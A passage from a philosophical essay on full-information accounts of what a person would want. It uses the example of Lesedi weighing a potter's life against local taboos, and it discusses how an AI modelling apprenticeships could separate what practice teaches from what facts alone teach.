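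A K that contains only facts would also let values in, because somebody still has to choose the facts and the form in which to present them, as with the table and the film of a potter's life. As Loeb points out, full-information theories also rely on the intuition that people's informed motives are better than their uninformed ones. Someone who restricts the information to statements goes further and decides that what Lesedi would want after reading counts and what she would want after practising does not.

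Learning facts and learning by practice still differ in degree. An elder, a Christian potter and a chemist can all accept a laboratory's finding that a pot contains asbestos, but no laboratory test can settle what a widow may touch. If the AI leaves out a relevant fact, a critic can point to it and ask for it to be added. It is harder to see what values an apprentice has absorbed from a teacher she loves, especially for the apprentice herself.

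For this reason, an AI that models apprenticeships should also report what the same person would want from the facts alone. People could then see what the practice had changed, and the AI could look for the cause by varying the teachers. If Lesedi comes to want a potter's life only when her teacher keeps the taboos, the change probably has more to do with the taboos, or the kind of people who keep them, than with the work itself. If she comes to want it under every teacher, including some who don't care about the taboos, the work is the more likely cause.
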